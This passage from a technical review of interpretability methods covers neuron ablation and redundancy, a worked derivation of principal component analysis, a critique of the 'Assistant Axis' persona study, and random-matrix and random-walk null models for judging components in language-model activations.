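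These results are hard to reconcile with Armstrong and colleagues' view that separate neurons form only where the training data was already separate at the level of tokens, because physical and social reasoning tasks are both in ordinary English. Kinds of reasoning may have their own neurons while school subjects do not, since biology and history exams both depend largely on recalling facts. Or selecting neurons by activity may miss the ones that matter, a limitation Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Applying Han and colleagues' method to school subjects would help decide between these two explanations.

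### Information the model contains but does not use

Researchers knew before these studies that a network may not use the information its units encode. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* had reported this for image classifiers in 2018. In work on language models, researchers had been ranking neurons with a probe and then judging the ranking with the same probe, which measures only whether the neurons encode a property such as grammatical number. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2022), Antverg and Belinkov also intervened on the neurons, and found that the information neurons encode is not the same as the information the model uses.

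Recent work also shows that decoding information from a model, or consistently finding the same units, does not establish how much the model needs those units. Armstrong and colleagues could decode academic subjects but barely separate them by removing units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units for each grammatical phenomenon using two halves of the sentence pairs, and the two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. More consistent sets were not significantly more important to the model (the correlation was 0.16). The effect of removal also varied greatly between models, from 20.91 points in Gemma to 0.76 in DeepSeek, even though the localiser found consistent units in all of them. They tested the removal of each set only on the phenomenon used to select it, so we don't know whether the units for one type of agreement are necessary for another.

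Forcing a unit on is a different test from switching it off. Wu and colleagues took single neurons that were highly selective for a concept and held them at a high value. The generated text got worse but did not shift towards the concept. Such a neuron may help represent the concept, but activating it alone is not enough to make the model write about it.

Hanna and colleagues used a stricter test, which keeps the activations in a small part of the model and replaces all the others with activations from another input. If the model can still do the task, that part is sufficient as well as necessary. They found such parts, called circuits, for ten tasks in five models. Circuits for different grammatical tasks shared few components, yet they did one another's tasks better than they did reasoning tasks. Low overlap between two sets of units therefore doesn't prove that the sets do different jobs.

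### When other parts compensate

Ablation can also miss units that the model uses. Suppose two units both signal that a subject is plural, each with an activation of 3, and a later layer uses whichever is larger. Removing either unit leaves the signal at 3, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither matters. Removing both lowers it to 0. A unit may also suppress its backup, which becomes active and takes over only when the first unit is removed. The damage is then smaller than the first unit's usual contribution.

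Training may encourage this kind of redundancy. The 2018 study of single directions found that networks that generalise well depend less on individual directions than networks that memorise their training examples. A capable model might therefore perform almost as well without one unit, even if that unit is active in the computation every time.

Switching a unit off can understate its importance if other units compensate for the loss, or overstate it if the replacement value is unnatural for the model. Both can happen in the same experiment, so a moderate drop in performance is hard to interpret without further tests. Comparing zero, mean and patched replacement values helps reveal damage caused by the replacement itself. Removing progressively larger groups of units helps reveal redundancy, provided the control groups grow at the same rate.

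Armstrong and colleagues removed between 0.5% and 20% of neurons. For Chinese in Mistral 7B, the extra loss was already 6.09 nats at 0.5% and levelled off at about 9 nats by 5%, so a small group of neurons performs most of the function and little else can replace it. Loss rose most gradually for English in all three models, which suggests that the neurons supporting it are spread more widely. For academic subjects, removing up to 20% of neurons did about as much damage as random removal. If each subject had a dedicated group of neurons with a few backups, removing that many should have done more damage than random removal, unless the method selected the wrong neurons.

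## Running principal component analysis on activations

PCA starts from a table of activations, with one row per observation (such as a text) and one column per unit. Choosing what to use as rows is the hard part, because it largely determines what the first component can represent.

### Deriving the components

First we centre the data by subtracting each unit's average over all rows, so that every column averages 0. Call the result X, with n rows and d columns. A row x has the score v · x along a direction v of length 1. The scores average 0, so their variance is the sum of their squares divided by n − 1, which we can write as

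variance along v = vᵀCv, where C = XᵀX / (n − 1)

C is the covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds each unit's variance, and the other entries measure how much each pair of units rises and falls together.

PC1 is the direction v with the largest variance. To find it, consider the vector Cv. If any part of Cv were at right angles to v, we could increase the variance by turning v slightly towards that part. At the maximum there is no such part, so Cv must be a multiple of v:

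Cv = λv

A vector with this property is an eigenvector of C, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ gives vᵀCv = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance along the eigenvector. PC1 is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

To find PC2, we subtract each row's projection onto PC1 and find the direction of greatest variance in what remains. This direction is the eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue, and it is orthogonal to PC1. We can repeat the step until no variance remains. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of all the units, so component k explains λₖ / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) of that total.

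### Five texts and two units

Suppose we record two units on five texts. The units average 4 and 10.

| Text | Activations | Centred | Score on PC1 | Score on PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 10) | (−3, 0) | −2.68 | −1.34 |
| B | (3, 8) | (−1, −2) | −1.79 | 1.34 |
| C | (4, 10) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (5, 10) | (1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| E | (7, 12) | (3, 2) | 3.58 | −0.45 |

The squares of the first centred column add up to 20, those of the second to 8, and the products of the two columns to 8. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives a covariance matrix with the rows (5, 2) and (2, 2). Its eigenvalues solve

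(5 − λ)(2 − λ) − 2 × 2 = λ² − 7λ + 6 = 0

so they are 6 and 1. PC1 lies along (2, 1), since multiplying the matrix by (2, 1) gives (12, 6), which is six times as long. PC2 lies along (1, −2). PC1 explains 6/7, or 86%, of the variance, and its variance of 6 is larger than that of either unit alone.

PC1 scaled to length 1 is (0.89, 0.45). These weights, called loadings, show how much each unit contributes to the component. A text's score is its position along the component. Text E, for example, scores 0.89 × 3 + 0.45 × 2 ≈ 3.58. However, some software multiplies the loadings by √λ, and studies of roles or personality traits often call a row's score its loading.

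The sign of a component is arbitrary, because (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.89, −0.45) describe the same line and capture the same variance. Two runs, layers or models can return opposite signs, so researchers have to align them before comparing scores. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), which ran PCA on vectors for 171 emotions in a Gemma model, set the sign by hand so that "happy" and "cheerful" were on the positive side.

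Components with similar eigenvalues are also poorly determined. If two eigenvalues are equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane of those two components explains the variance equally well. In the emotion study, PC2 and PC3 explained similar shares of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6%. This is consistent with an earlier finding the paper cites, that arousal (how activated an emotion is) was a mixture of the second and third components, and that the mixture changed from layer to layer.

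Software usually computes the singular value decomposition of the centred data, X = UΣVᵀ, instead of forming the covariance matrix, which would have almost 17 million entries for 4,096 units. The columns of V are the components, the rows of UΣ are the scores, and each singular value σ on the diagonal of Σ gives an eigenvalue through λ = σ² / (n − 1). In the example, the singular values are 4.90 and 2, which give eigenvalues of 24/4 = 6 and 4/4 = 1. However many units there are, n centred rows can have at most n − 1 components with non-zero variance.

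### Skipping the centring, or rescaling each unit

Without centring, PCA finds the direction in which the rows are farthest from zero instead of farthest from one another. In the example, the first direction becomes (0.39, 0.92), which points almost exactly at the average text, (4, 10). It accounts for 98% of the sum of squares but mostly describes what the five texts have in common. Real activations usually have a large shared average too, so a very dominant first component is a reason to check that the code centres the data. Massive activations can also make the first component dominant, even in centred data.

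Dividing each unit by its standard deviation replaces the covariance matrix with the correlation matrix. The two units have a correlation of 0.63, so the eigenvalues become 1.63 and 0.37, and PC1 moves from (2, 1) to (1, 1). With two positively correlated units, PC1 is always (1, 1) after rescaling, whichever unit varied more before.

Once the extreme values have been dealt with, centring the activations without rescaling them is the better default. Rescaling makes sense for measurements on unrelated scales, such as height and income, but units at one site in a transformer already share a scale, and a unit that varies more usually has more effect on what the next layer computes. Rescaling also makes the result depend on the axes we started from, which removes PCA's main advantage for the residual stream.

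### The rows decide the question

Suppose activations vary for three reasons, each with its own direction in the layer: the type of token (such as noun or bracket), the topic of the text, and its domain. The variance is 20 between tokens of the same text, 2 between texts of the same domain, and 1 between domains. Each text has 100 tokens and each domain 200 texts. If the differences between tokens and between texts average out like independent noise, the shares of variance are:

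| One row for each | Token type | Topic | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| Text (average of its tokens) | 6% | 63% | 31% |
| Domain (average of its texts) | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

The same activations give three different first components, depending on what each row represents. With one row per token, PCA finds the directions along which tokens differ most, and the domain hardly appears. With one row per domain, averaging removes almost all other variation, so the domain explains 99% of the variance between rows but only 4% of the variance between tokens. A figure for explained variance therefore means little without a description of the rows.

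The share of variance a component explains also depends on the number of rows. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) ran PCA on sets of six emotion vectors and found that the first two components explained more than half the variance in every set. Six rows have at most five components, so the first two must explain at least 40%. *Under Pressure* (2026) reports 59.5% for PC1 from seven rows, each an average for one way of framing a prompt. The 26.7% that PC1 explained across 171 emotions is lower, but a share that large is harder to get from so many rows.

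Explained variance is most informative when a theory predicts it. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes. A model that tracked each process separately would need 10 dimensions to hold 95% of the variance in its activations, while one that tracked all combinations jointly would need 135. During training, the number of dimensions needed fell to about 10. The main model had only 120 dimensions, so it could not have reached 135, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

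The rows can also be differences between matched pairs, such as a sentence's activations in the past tense minus those in the present. Subtraction cancels whatever the two versions share, including the topic. But if every pair tests the same property, centring removes the effect the pairs were built to isolate. Suppose each difference contains a shift of 5 along a tense direction, plus random variation with a variance of 1 in every direction. The average difference is 5 along the tense direction, so subtracting it leaves only the random variation. Without centring, the mean square along the tense direction would be 5² + 1 = 26, compared with 1 along any perpendicular direction. For such pairs, it is simpler to skip PCA and use the average difference.

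PCA is more useful when each row is the activation difference for a separate property. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, built one row for each of 385 personality traits by subtracting a model's average activations at one pole, such as "warm", from those at the other, such as "cold". They note that the order of the poles is arbitrary and argue that swapping them only flips the sign of that trait's position. This is exactly true only if the data isn't centred. With centring, swapping the poles of some traits changes the average that is subtracted from every row, although the effect is small if that average is already close to zero.

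### A full case: the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used PCA to map the characters that a chat model can play, including the helpful assistant it plays by default. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in these steps:

1. They developed a list of 275 roles with another model, Claude Sonnet 4. The list ranges from "consultant" and "teacher" to "ghost" and "hive".
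2. For each role, they combined five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. They also collected 1,200 default responses, with either no system prompt or one that told the model to respond as itself.
3. A judge model sorted the responses. "Fully" role-playing meant taking on the role without mentioning being an AI. "Somewhat" meant showing features of the role while still identifying as an AI. They discarded responses that did neither.
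4. They averaged the residual stream in the middle layer over all response tokens, separately for "fully" and "somewhat" responses. They kept a category if the role had at least ten responses in it, so one role could produce two vectors.
5. They subtracted the average vector and ran PCA. The paper calls this step standardising, but it describes only centring, not rescaling.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
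|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors (rows) | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components needed for 70% of the variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |

Because every role answers the same questions, averaging removes much of the variation due to subject matter. The judge's filter makes this less effective, since it may remove a role's responses to some questions and not others. A vector averaged from ten responses also has up to 120 times the noise variance of one averaged from 1,200, but PCA weights them equally.

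In all three models, PC1 had characters such as "bard" and "ghost" at one end and roles such as "evaluator" and "reviewer" at the other. The models have different units, so their components cannot be compared directly. Lu and colleagues instead compared how the components arrange the same roles, by computing each role vector's cosine similarity with the component and correlating these values across models. For PC1, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For PC2, Qwen and Llama had a correlation of 0.89, but neither had a correlation above 0.61 with Gemma.

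The default assistant was not one of the rows, so its position is a separate check. On a scale where 0 is the position of the most extreme role and 0.5 is halfway between the two extremes, it was at 0.03 on PC1 and between 0.27 and 0.50 on the next nine components. PC1 therefore seemed to measure how much a role resembles the default assistant.

The 70% in the table refers only to differences between role averages, so it does not show that a handful of directions describes most of what the model computes in a chat. When Lu and colleagues applied the persona components to 18,777 assistant responses from LMSYS-CHAT-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, they explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance. Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the rest reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

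### PC1 and the simple mean difference

Lu and colleagues defined their final Assistant Axis as the average default activation minus the average of all the "fully" role-playing vectors, rather than as PC1. The cosine similarity between this axis and PC1 was above 0.60 in every layer and above 0.71 in the middle layer.

A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. That is far closer than chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but only about half of the mean difference's squared length lies along PC1. Some of the rest may be specific to the default responses. The role vectors need not contain that part, so PCA on them could miss it.

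They recommend the mean difference because PC1 may not have the same meaning in another model. In their own experiments with Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of one of their main models, PC1 did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default assistant was not at one end. When they used each direction to keep activations from moving too far from the assistant end, PC1 also prevented fewer harmful responses than the mean difference did.

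The name "Assistant Axis" can refer to either the leading component or the mean difference, and a summary by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, uses it for both. The original abstract of *The Assistant Axis* called the axis the leading component, but the conference version's abstract says only that the axis exists in the models' activation space. A later study, *Many Are My Names* (2026), used a mean difference from the start. It ran the same 40 neutral prompts twice, once with no system prompt and once with a system prompt that assigned one of four characters, so the questions were identical in both conditions.

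The mean difference is better for a known contrast because it measures that contrast directly. PCA was useful here because it produced a candidate contrast without labels for which roles resembled an assistant. The value of that result depends on whether PC1 would have been similar with other roles.

### How the list of roles shapes PC1

If a share p of the rows lies at a distance D from the rest along some direction, the separation adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance along that direction. Suppose fantastical characters are at a distance of 4 from ordinary ones, and no other direction has a variance above 1. If they make up 30% of the list, they add 0.3 × 0.7 × 16 = 3.36, and PC1 will separate them from the rest. If they make up 3%, they add only 0.47, and PC1 will probably reflect something else, even though the model is the same.

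Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, came close to testing this. They used the same 240 questions as Lu and colleagues, but with 75 roles at five levels of social scale, from "Worried Parent" to "World Bank President". In Qwen3-32B, which Lu and colleagues had also studied, PC1 followed social scale and explained 46% of the variance. Its cosine with the mean difference between large-scale and small-scale roles was 0.98. The default assistant was at the 44th percentile of the roles on PC1, whereas Lu and colleagues had found it at one end.

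Social scale and the Assistant Axis are different directions, with a cosine of only 0.23 and 0.35 in two smaller models. Qin and colleagues designed their list to vary in scale, and PC1 captured scale. But the list may not be the only reason for the different result, because they also kept one vector per role and did not filter the responses in the larger models.

The agreement between models in the original study is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because all three models played the same 275 roles and answered the same questions. If the list contains large groups of mystical characters and office workers, any model that represents the difference between them could produce a similar PC1. The correlation above 0.92 shows that the result isn't peculiar to one model, but not that the assistant contrast would dominate with another list of roles.

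Averaging over response tokens also captures differences in wording, since a model playing a bard writes differently from one playing an analyst. Lu and colleagues passed the responses from Gemma's chat version through its base version, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. The base version's first component had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the chat version's. They conclude that the structure probably exists before assistant training. But both versions processed identical text, so some of the agreement could come from the wording alone.

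Qin and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving the model the same continuation after every role prompt. The roles still ranked in almost the same order by scale, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 in the two smaller models. In a separate test that controlled for emotion and formality, however, scale accounted for much less of the variation during a shared continuation than at the end of the role prompt (4% versus 94% in Qwen3-8B). A role can therefore affect activations without changing the words, but the share of variance in role averages may depend heavily on what the model writes.

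In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call the evidence for a low-dimensional persona space promising but limited, because it comes from one study with 275 roles. That seems fair, and the later result on social scale is a concrete reason for caution.

### Two vectors for one role

Beckmann and Butlin describe the data as 275 points, one per role, but the PCA used 377 to 463, depending on the model, because many roles have both a "fully" and a "somewhat" vector. At least 188 roles must have both in Qwen (463 − 275), at least 173 in Gemma, and at least 102 in Llama.

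The two categories differ in whether the model still identifies as an AI, which is very close to what PC1 supposedly represents. Each category can contain at most 275 vectors, so the share of "somewhat" vectors in Qwen's rows, p, must be between 41% and 59%. Throughout that range, p(1 − p) is close to its maximum of 0.25. If the two categories were 3 apart along some direction, the split alone would add p(1 − p) × 3², or about 2.2, to the variance there. If the variance were 1 in every other direction, PC1 would separate "somewhat" from "fully" even if the roles had no assistant-like order.

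The order of the roles doesn't rule this out. Lu and colleagues observed that models usually keep their AI identity when asked to be a researcher, a debugger or a lawyer. Such roles are likely to produce "somewhat" vectors, while "ghost" is more likely to produce a "fully" vector, so the type of role is probably correlated with the category. However, the result for Llama 3.1 70B suggests that building the rows this way does not guarantee an assistant-like PC1. Running PCA on the "fully" vectors alone, or on one combined vector per role, would be a simple way to measure the effect.

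### What the rerun with traits answers

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, such as "calm" and "flippant". For each trait, they wrote prompts that encouraged it and prompts that discouraged it, then subtracted the average activation under the discouraging prompts from the average under the encouraging ones. It took four components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama. PC1 ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive traits, and its correlations between models were above 0.81.

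The rerun has only one row per trait, which avoids the problem of double vectors. Subtraction also cancels much of the general effect of being told how to behave, since both prompts give such instructions. If the original PC1 had come only from the contrast between "fully" and "somewhat", there would be little reason to expect a similar component in the rerun.

How closely the traits at one end of PC1 match the default assistant depends on the model. The paper lists the five traits at each end of PC1, and also the five whose vectors are most similar to the default assistant's activation. In Gemma, the five traits at one end are also the five most similar to the assistant: calm, methodical, conscientious, moderate and structuralist. In Llama, three of the five match. In Qwen, none do, although the traits at that end, such as "calm" and "serious", would suit an assistant. The trait results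 therefore support the original interpretation well in Gemma but only loosely in Qwen.

The rerun also doesn't show whether the result depends on the choice of list, because Claude Sonnet 4 helped to write both lists. Geng and colleagues instead took their traits from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller and older model, PC1 explained 37% of the variance and separated traits such as "knowledgeable", "diligent" and "precise" from their opposites. PC2 explained 22% and separated warm traits from cold ones. PC1 again has disciplined traits at one end, which suggests that this part of the result does not depend on one list. But friendliness, which one might also expect of an assistant, falls mostly on PC2.

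## Telling real components from noise and smoothness

PCA returns a full set of ordered components from any table of numbers. To judge a component, we need to know what PCA would return from pure noise and from rows that merely change gradually from one to the next.

### What PCA returns from pure noise

Suppose we record 5,000 units on 400 texts, and every activation is an independent random number with a variance of 1. All directions have the same true variance, so there are no real components to find. But PCA picks the direction along which the activations for these 400 texts vary most, and with 5,000 units to combine, it can find one whose variance in the sample is far higher than its true variance.

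The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the size of this effect. Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, derives it for d independent units with noise variance σ² and n rows, where both d and n are large. All the non-zero eigenvalues then lie between a lower and an upper edge:

λ± = σ²(1 ± √γ)², where γ = d/n

Here γ is 12.5, so the upper edge is (1 + 3.54)², or about 20.6. PC1 seems to have 20.6 times the noise variance, and even the last component has about 6.4 times. The total variance is 5,000, so PC1 explains about 0.4% of it. The effect depends on the number of rows:

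| Rows of noise (5,000 units) | Top eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 148 | 3.0% |
| 400 | 20.6 | 0.4% |
| 5,000 | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 | 0.03% |

Lu and colleagues' tables of role vectors had roughly the shape of the second row. Noise of that shape would need more than 200 components to explain 70% of the variance, while their tables needed between 4 and 19. Their components are therefore not pure noise, though this comparison doesn't show what they represent.

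### How strong a real direction has to be

Now suppose one direction v has extra variance β on top of the noise. Baron shows that PCA can detect it only if β is greater than σ²√γ, which in the example is 3.54 times the noise variance. Below this threshold, PC1 is essentially unrelated to v, even though v has more variance than any other direction. Above it, the top eigenvalue λ and the cosine c between PC1 and v are given by

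λ = (σ² + β)(1 + γσ²/β)

c² = (1 − γσ⁴/β²) / (1 + γσ²/β)

For 400 rows, 5,000 units and a noise variance of 1, this gives:

| Extra variance β | True variance along v | Top eigenvalue | Cosine of PC1 with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 20.6 | about 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 21.0 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 11 | 24.8 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 51 | 63.8 | 0.89 |

With ten times the noise variance, the direction is clearly detectable, but PC1 is about 51 degrees away from it, and 61% of PC1's squared length is noise. Its eigenvalue is more than twice the true variance. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 between PC1 and the true direction would take about 2,400 rows, and with fewer than 50 rows PCA could not detect the direction. So a component can be real while its loadings are mostly wrong, which matters to anyone who interprets the loadings or uses the component for steering.

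### Why this null is too easy for activations

An eigenvalue above the Marchenko–Pastur edge is evidence against independent noise with equal variance, but activations can violate that assumption in uninteresting ways. Two papers that apply the edge directly to language models therefore make claims that are too strong. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) treats eigenvalues above the edge as structured directions relevant to the task. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) plots the edge against the eigenvalues from successive layers of BERT-base and describes the outliers as structured or causal information.

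Uneven variance can push an eigenvalue above the edge even when no two units vary together. Suppose all 5,000 units are independent, but one has a variance of 30 instead of 1. The formula above, with β = 29, gives a top eigenvalue of 42.9, twice the edge, and PC1 would mostly be that one unit. Massive activations are an extreme version of this problem.

Dependent rows are a worse problem. Suppose the 400 rows are ten tokens from each of 40 texts, and the tokens in a text have identical activations. Only 40 rows are distinct, so the top eigenvalue of pure noise is 148. All 39 non-zero components would lie above 20.6 and look real. Tokens in real texts are less similar than this, but the error is in the same direction. Economists face the same problem. In *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) warn of spurious relationships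 when the rows are successive values of slowly changing series.

*EigenTrack* (2025), which uses eigenvalues to detect hallucinations, argues that the law does fit language models because layer normalisation centres the activations and equalises their variance, and training leaves the dimensions only weakly correlated. But the law requires each unit to have the same variance across tokens, and layer normalisation doesn't ensure this because it rescales each token's vector across the units. The method also analyses a sliding window of neighbouring tokens, so its rows are dependent. Distance from the law was among *EigenTrack*'s most predictive signals, so it can still be a useful input to a classifier, but it isn't a significance test. Baron also cautions that real covariance matrices are unlikely to be as simple as one signal plus uniform noise.

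### Parallel analysis

A better null uses the data itself. Parallel analysis works like this:

1. Centre the table, run PCA and record the eigenvalues.
2. Shuffle each unit's activations among the rows, separately for every unit.
3. Run PCA on the shuffled table and record its eigenvalues.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 100 times.
5. Compare the real PC1 with the shuffled first components, PC2 with the shuffled second components, and so on. Stop at the first component that does not exceed, say, 95% of its shuffled counterparts.

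Shuffling keeps each unit's variance but breaks the correlations between units. In the example where one unit has a variance of 30, the shuffled tables would also have a top eigenvalue of about 42.9, so PC1 would no longer pass the test.

*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves that in certain high-dimensional models this procedure reliably selects the large components but misses smaller ones. One reason is that shuffling keeps the variance from the large components but spreads it out as noise. Suppose a dominant direction adds a variance of 1,000, spread evenly over the 5,000 units. Each unit's variance rises from 1 to 1.2, which raises the shuffled edge from 20.6 to 24.7. A second direction with β = 9 has an eigenvalue of 23.9, so the procedure misses it, though it would select it if the dominant direction were absent.

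Shuffling also fails when some rows are much noisier than others, as can happen with Lu and colleagues' role vectors. In our example, a single row with 120 times the usual noise would produce an eigenvalue of about 1,500, and PC1 would point almost exactly at that row. Shuffling would scatter the row's large values over all 400 rows, giving the shuffled tables a top eigenvalue of only about 27, so PC1 would easily pass the test even though it mostly reflects one row's noise.

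*Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) remedies this by leaving every number in place and flipping its sign with a probability of one half. The noisy row keeps its length, so the comparison tables also have an eigenvalue of about 1,500, and PC1 correctly fails the test. Sign flips seem safer for activations, where both units and rows differ in variance.

Neither version handles dependent rows, because both remove the similarity between rows. The simplest solution is again to average the tokens in each text first. Even a sound parallel analysis tests only whether units vary together more than expected by chance. In a trained layer they nearly always do, so the test is more useful for deciding how many components to keep than for showing that PC1 is interesting.

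### Do the components come back?

A component that generalises beyond one sample should also have high variance in new texts. In the pure-noise example, PC1 has a variance of 20.6 in the 400 texts used to find it and only 1 in new texts. When there is a real direction with β = 10, its variance is 24.8 in the original texts and about 4.9 in new ones. Variance in new texts separates the two cases much more clearly, so explained variance on held-out texts is worth reporting, and it is easy to compute.

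A split-half test compares the directions themselves. We divide the texts into two halves, run PCA on each, and measure how far the first k components span the same space:

overlap = (sum of squared cosines between all pairs of components) / k

Each pair takes one component from each half. An overlap of 1 means the two spaces are identical, and unrelated spaces have an overlap of about k/d. Comparing whole spaces avoids mistaking a stable space for an unstable one when components with similar eigenvalues mix. Suppose one half gives the components (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the other gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0). Matching them in order gives cosines of only 0.6 in size, but the overlap is (0.36 + 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.36) / 2 = 1, because both sets span the same plane and the choice of axes within it is arbitrary.

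A direction can be real even when its estimates from the two halves differ moderately. With β = 10 and 200 rows in each half, each half's PC1 has a cosine of 0.46 with the true direction, so the two PC1s have a cosine of only about 0.21 with each other, though chance would give about 0.014.

The bootstrap avoids halving the data by drawing 400 rows at random from the original 400, with repeats allowed. It compares the new components with the original ones over many draws. The agreement comes out too high because each draw contains about 63% of the original rows, so the same noise affects both sets of components. Running the same bootstrap on sign-flipped data shows how much agreement to expect from noise.

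The choice of what to split matters as much as the formula. Splitting Lu and colleagues' questions in two would test whether the role vectors are well measured, and splitting the roles would test whether PC1 depends on a few of them. Qin and colleagues used a different list of roles and found that PC1 followed social scale, which neither split would have revealed. To detect that kind of change, we need texts from another source, ideally collected by someone else for another purpose.

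A component can pass all these tests because of the architecture and the texts alone, so the re-randomised network used as a baseline for selective units is worth running here too. It shows how much variance the first components explain, and which domains they separate, when the network has learned nothing.

### Arcs and waves from smooth data

When rows are ordered, for example by layer, token position or training checkpoint, and neighbouring rows are similar, PCA produces shapes that look meaningful even if the process that generated the rows is random.

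The clearest case is a random walk, in which each row equals the previous row plus an independent random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out its components when the number of dimensions is much larger than the number of steps. In so many dimensions, any two steps are almost at right angles. The similarity between two points on the walk therefore depends almost entirely on how many steps they share, and every long walk has nearly the same table of similarities between its points. The eigenvectors of that table are waves. For a walk of n steps, the score on component k at step t is proportional to

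cos(πkt/n)

and the eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k² when n is large. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component k explains this share of the variance:

6 / (π²k²)

| Component | Share of variance | Scores over the walk |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 60.8% | From one end to the other |
| PC2 | 15.2% | Out and back once |
| PC3 | 6.8% | One and a half cycles |
| PC4 | 3.8% | Two cycles |

The first 12 components of a high-dimensional random walk explain about 95% of its variance, and the first 66 explain about 99%. By contrast, PC1 would explain under 0.2% of the variance in 1,000 independent rows of noise with 10,000 dimensions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of that size, and its component scores closely matched the predicted waves.

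Plotting two such waves against each other gives a Lissajous curve, which for PC1 and PC2 is a parabola. Every step was random, so the process did not change course halfway through and come back, although the parabola makes it look as if it did.

The result is fairly robust. Momentum, which makes each step partly repeat the last one, leaves the shares of variance unchanged for very long walks. A constant drift dominates PC1, and the remaining components behave like those of a walk without drift. A pull towards the origin leaves the early part of the walk unchanged but flattens the eigenvalues later. At full strength, the pull makes the rows independent and the pattern disappears. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein ran PCA on the weights of two image classifiers during training, the shares resembled those of a random walk with drift.

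Smoothness produces the same shapes without a random walk. Shinn described these "phantom oscillations" in 2023. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, summarise the finding: PCA returns waves from signals that are smooth in time or space, and from brief signals that are slightly shifted relative to one another. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect of shifts with a short calculation. Suppose every neuron i produces the same bump z(t), scaled by aᵢ and shifted by a small time τᵢ. Its activity is then

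aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

The second term gives PCA another component, shaped like the slope of the bump, even though there was only one event. The same would happen in a transformer if many units responded to one thing at slightly different layers. Biologists call a related pattern the horseshoe. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* derives it for cells with a simple order, where the first two components are also trigonometric curves.

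### Plots across layers and tokens

Because the residual stream is a running sum, its path through the layers resembles a walk with one step per block. If the outputs of 32 blocks were equal in size and unrelated in direction, PC1 would run from the first layer to the last, and PC2 would turn around near layer 16, or later if later blocks added larger vectors. Summing the outputs would be enough to produce this turn, so the turn alone wouldn't show that the model had stopped interpreting its input and started preparing its output.

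Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made plots of this kind in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, while studying why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. They took the last token of each prompt in the TruthfulQA question set and used one row for each combination of prompt and layer. In six models, the rows formed smooth curves ordered by layer, which the researchers interpret as a consistent evolution of the model's representations.

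Liu and colleagues did not compare the curves with a random walk or an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the shape reflects anything beyond addition. The growth of the residual stream adds to the problem. They report that the average vector length rose from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31, so the late layers have an enormous influence on the components. (They attribute these figures to Llama 3.2 1B, which has only 16 layers, so the figures probably come from a larger model.)

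Their stability check doesn't rule out smoothness as the cause of the curves. They compared 450 prompts with and without the final question mark and found a correlation above 0.98 between the scores on PC1. But they projected both versions onto the same components, and a curve caused by smoothness would also remain after removing a question mark. The check also used a table with one row per prompt and all layers joined end to end, while the curves came from a different table.

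The comparisons between fine-tuned models are more informative, because smoothness affects all of them. The third component of a model trained only on safety data had a cosine of 0.84 with a shared reference, compared with over 0.98 for models trained on general data. This may well be a real difference, but a third component can easily mix with its neighbours, so the overlap of the first three components would be a safer measure.

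A suitable null for layer plots would keep the size of every block's contribution and scramble its direction:

1. For each layer, subtract the previous layer's activations to get what the block added.
2. Rotate these additions by a random rotation, using the same one for all prompts at that layer and a new one for the next layer.
3. Add the rotated vectors up again and run PCA.

Using one rotation per layer keeps the differences between prompts within each block's output but removes any coordination between blocks. If the real curve matches the scrambled ones in shape and explained variance, it mainly shows that the residual stream is a sum.

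*Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of token compression, counted how many components explain 99% of the variance along a trajectory. It then repeated the count on random walks with steps of the same lengths, taken in random order and in random directions.

| Model size | Real trajectory | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| 360 million parameters | 15.3 | 18.3 |
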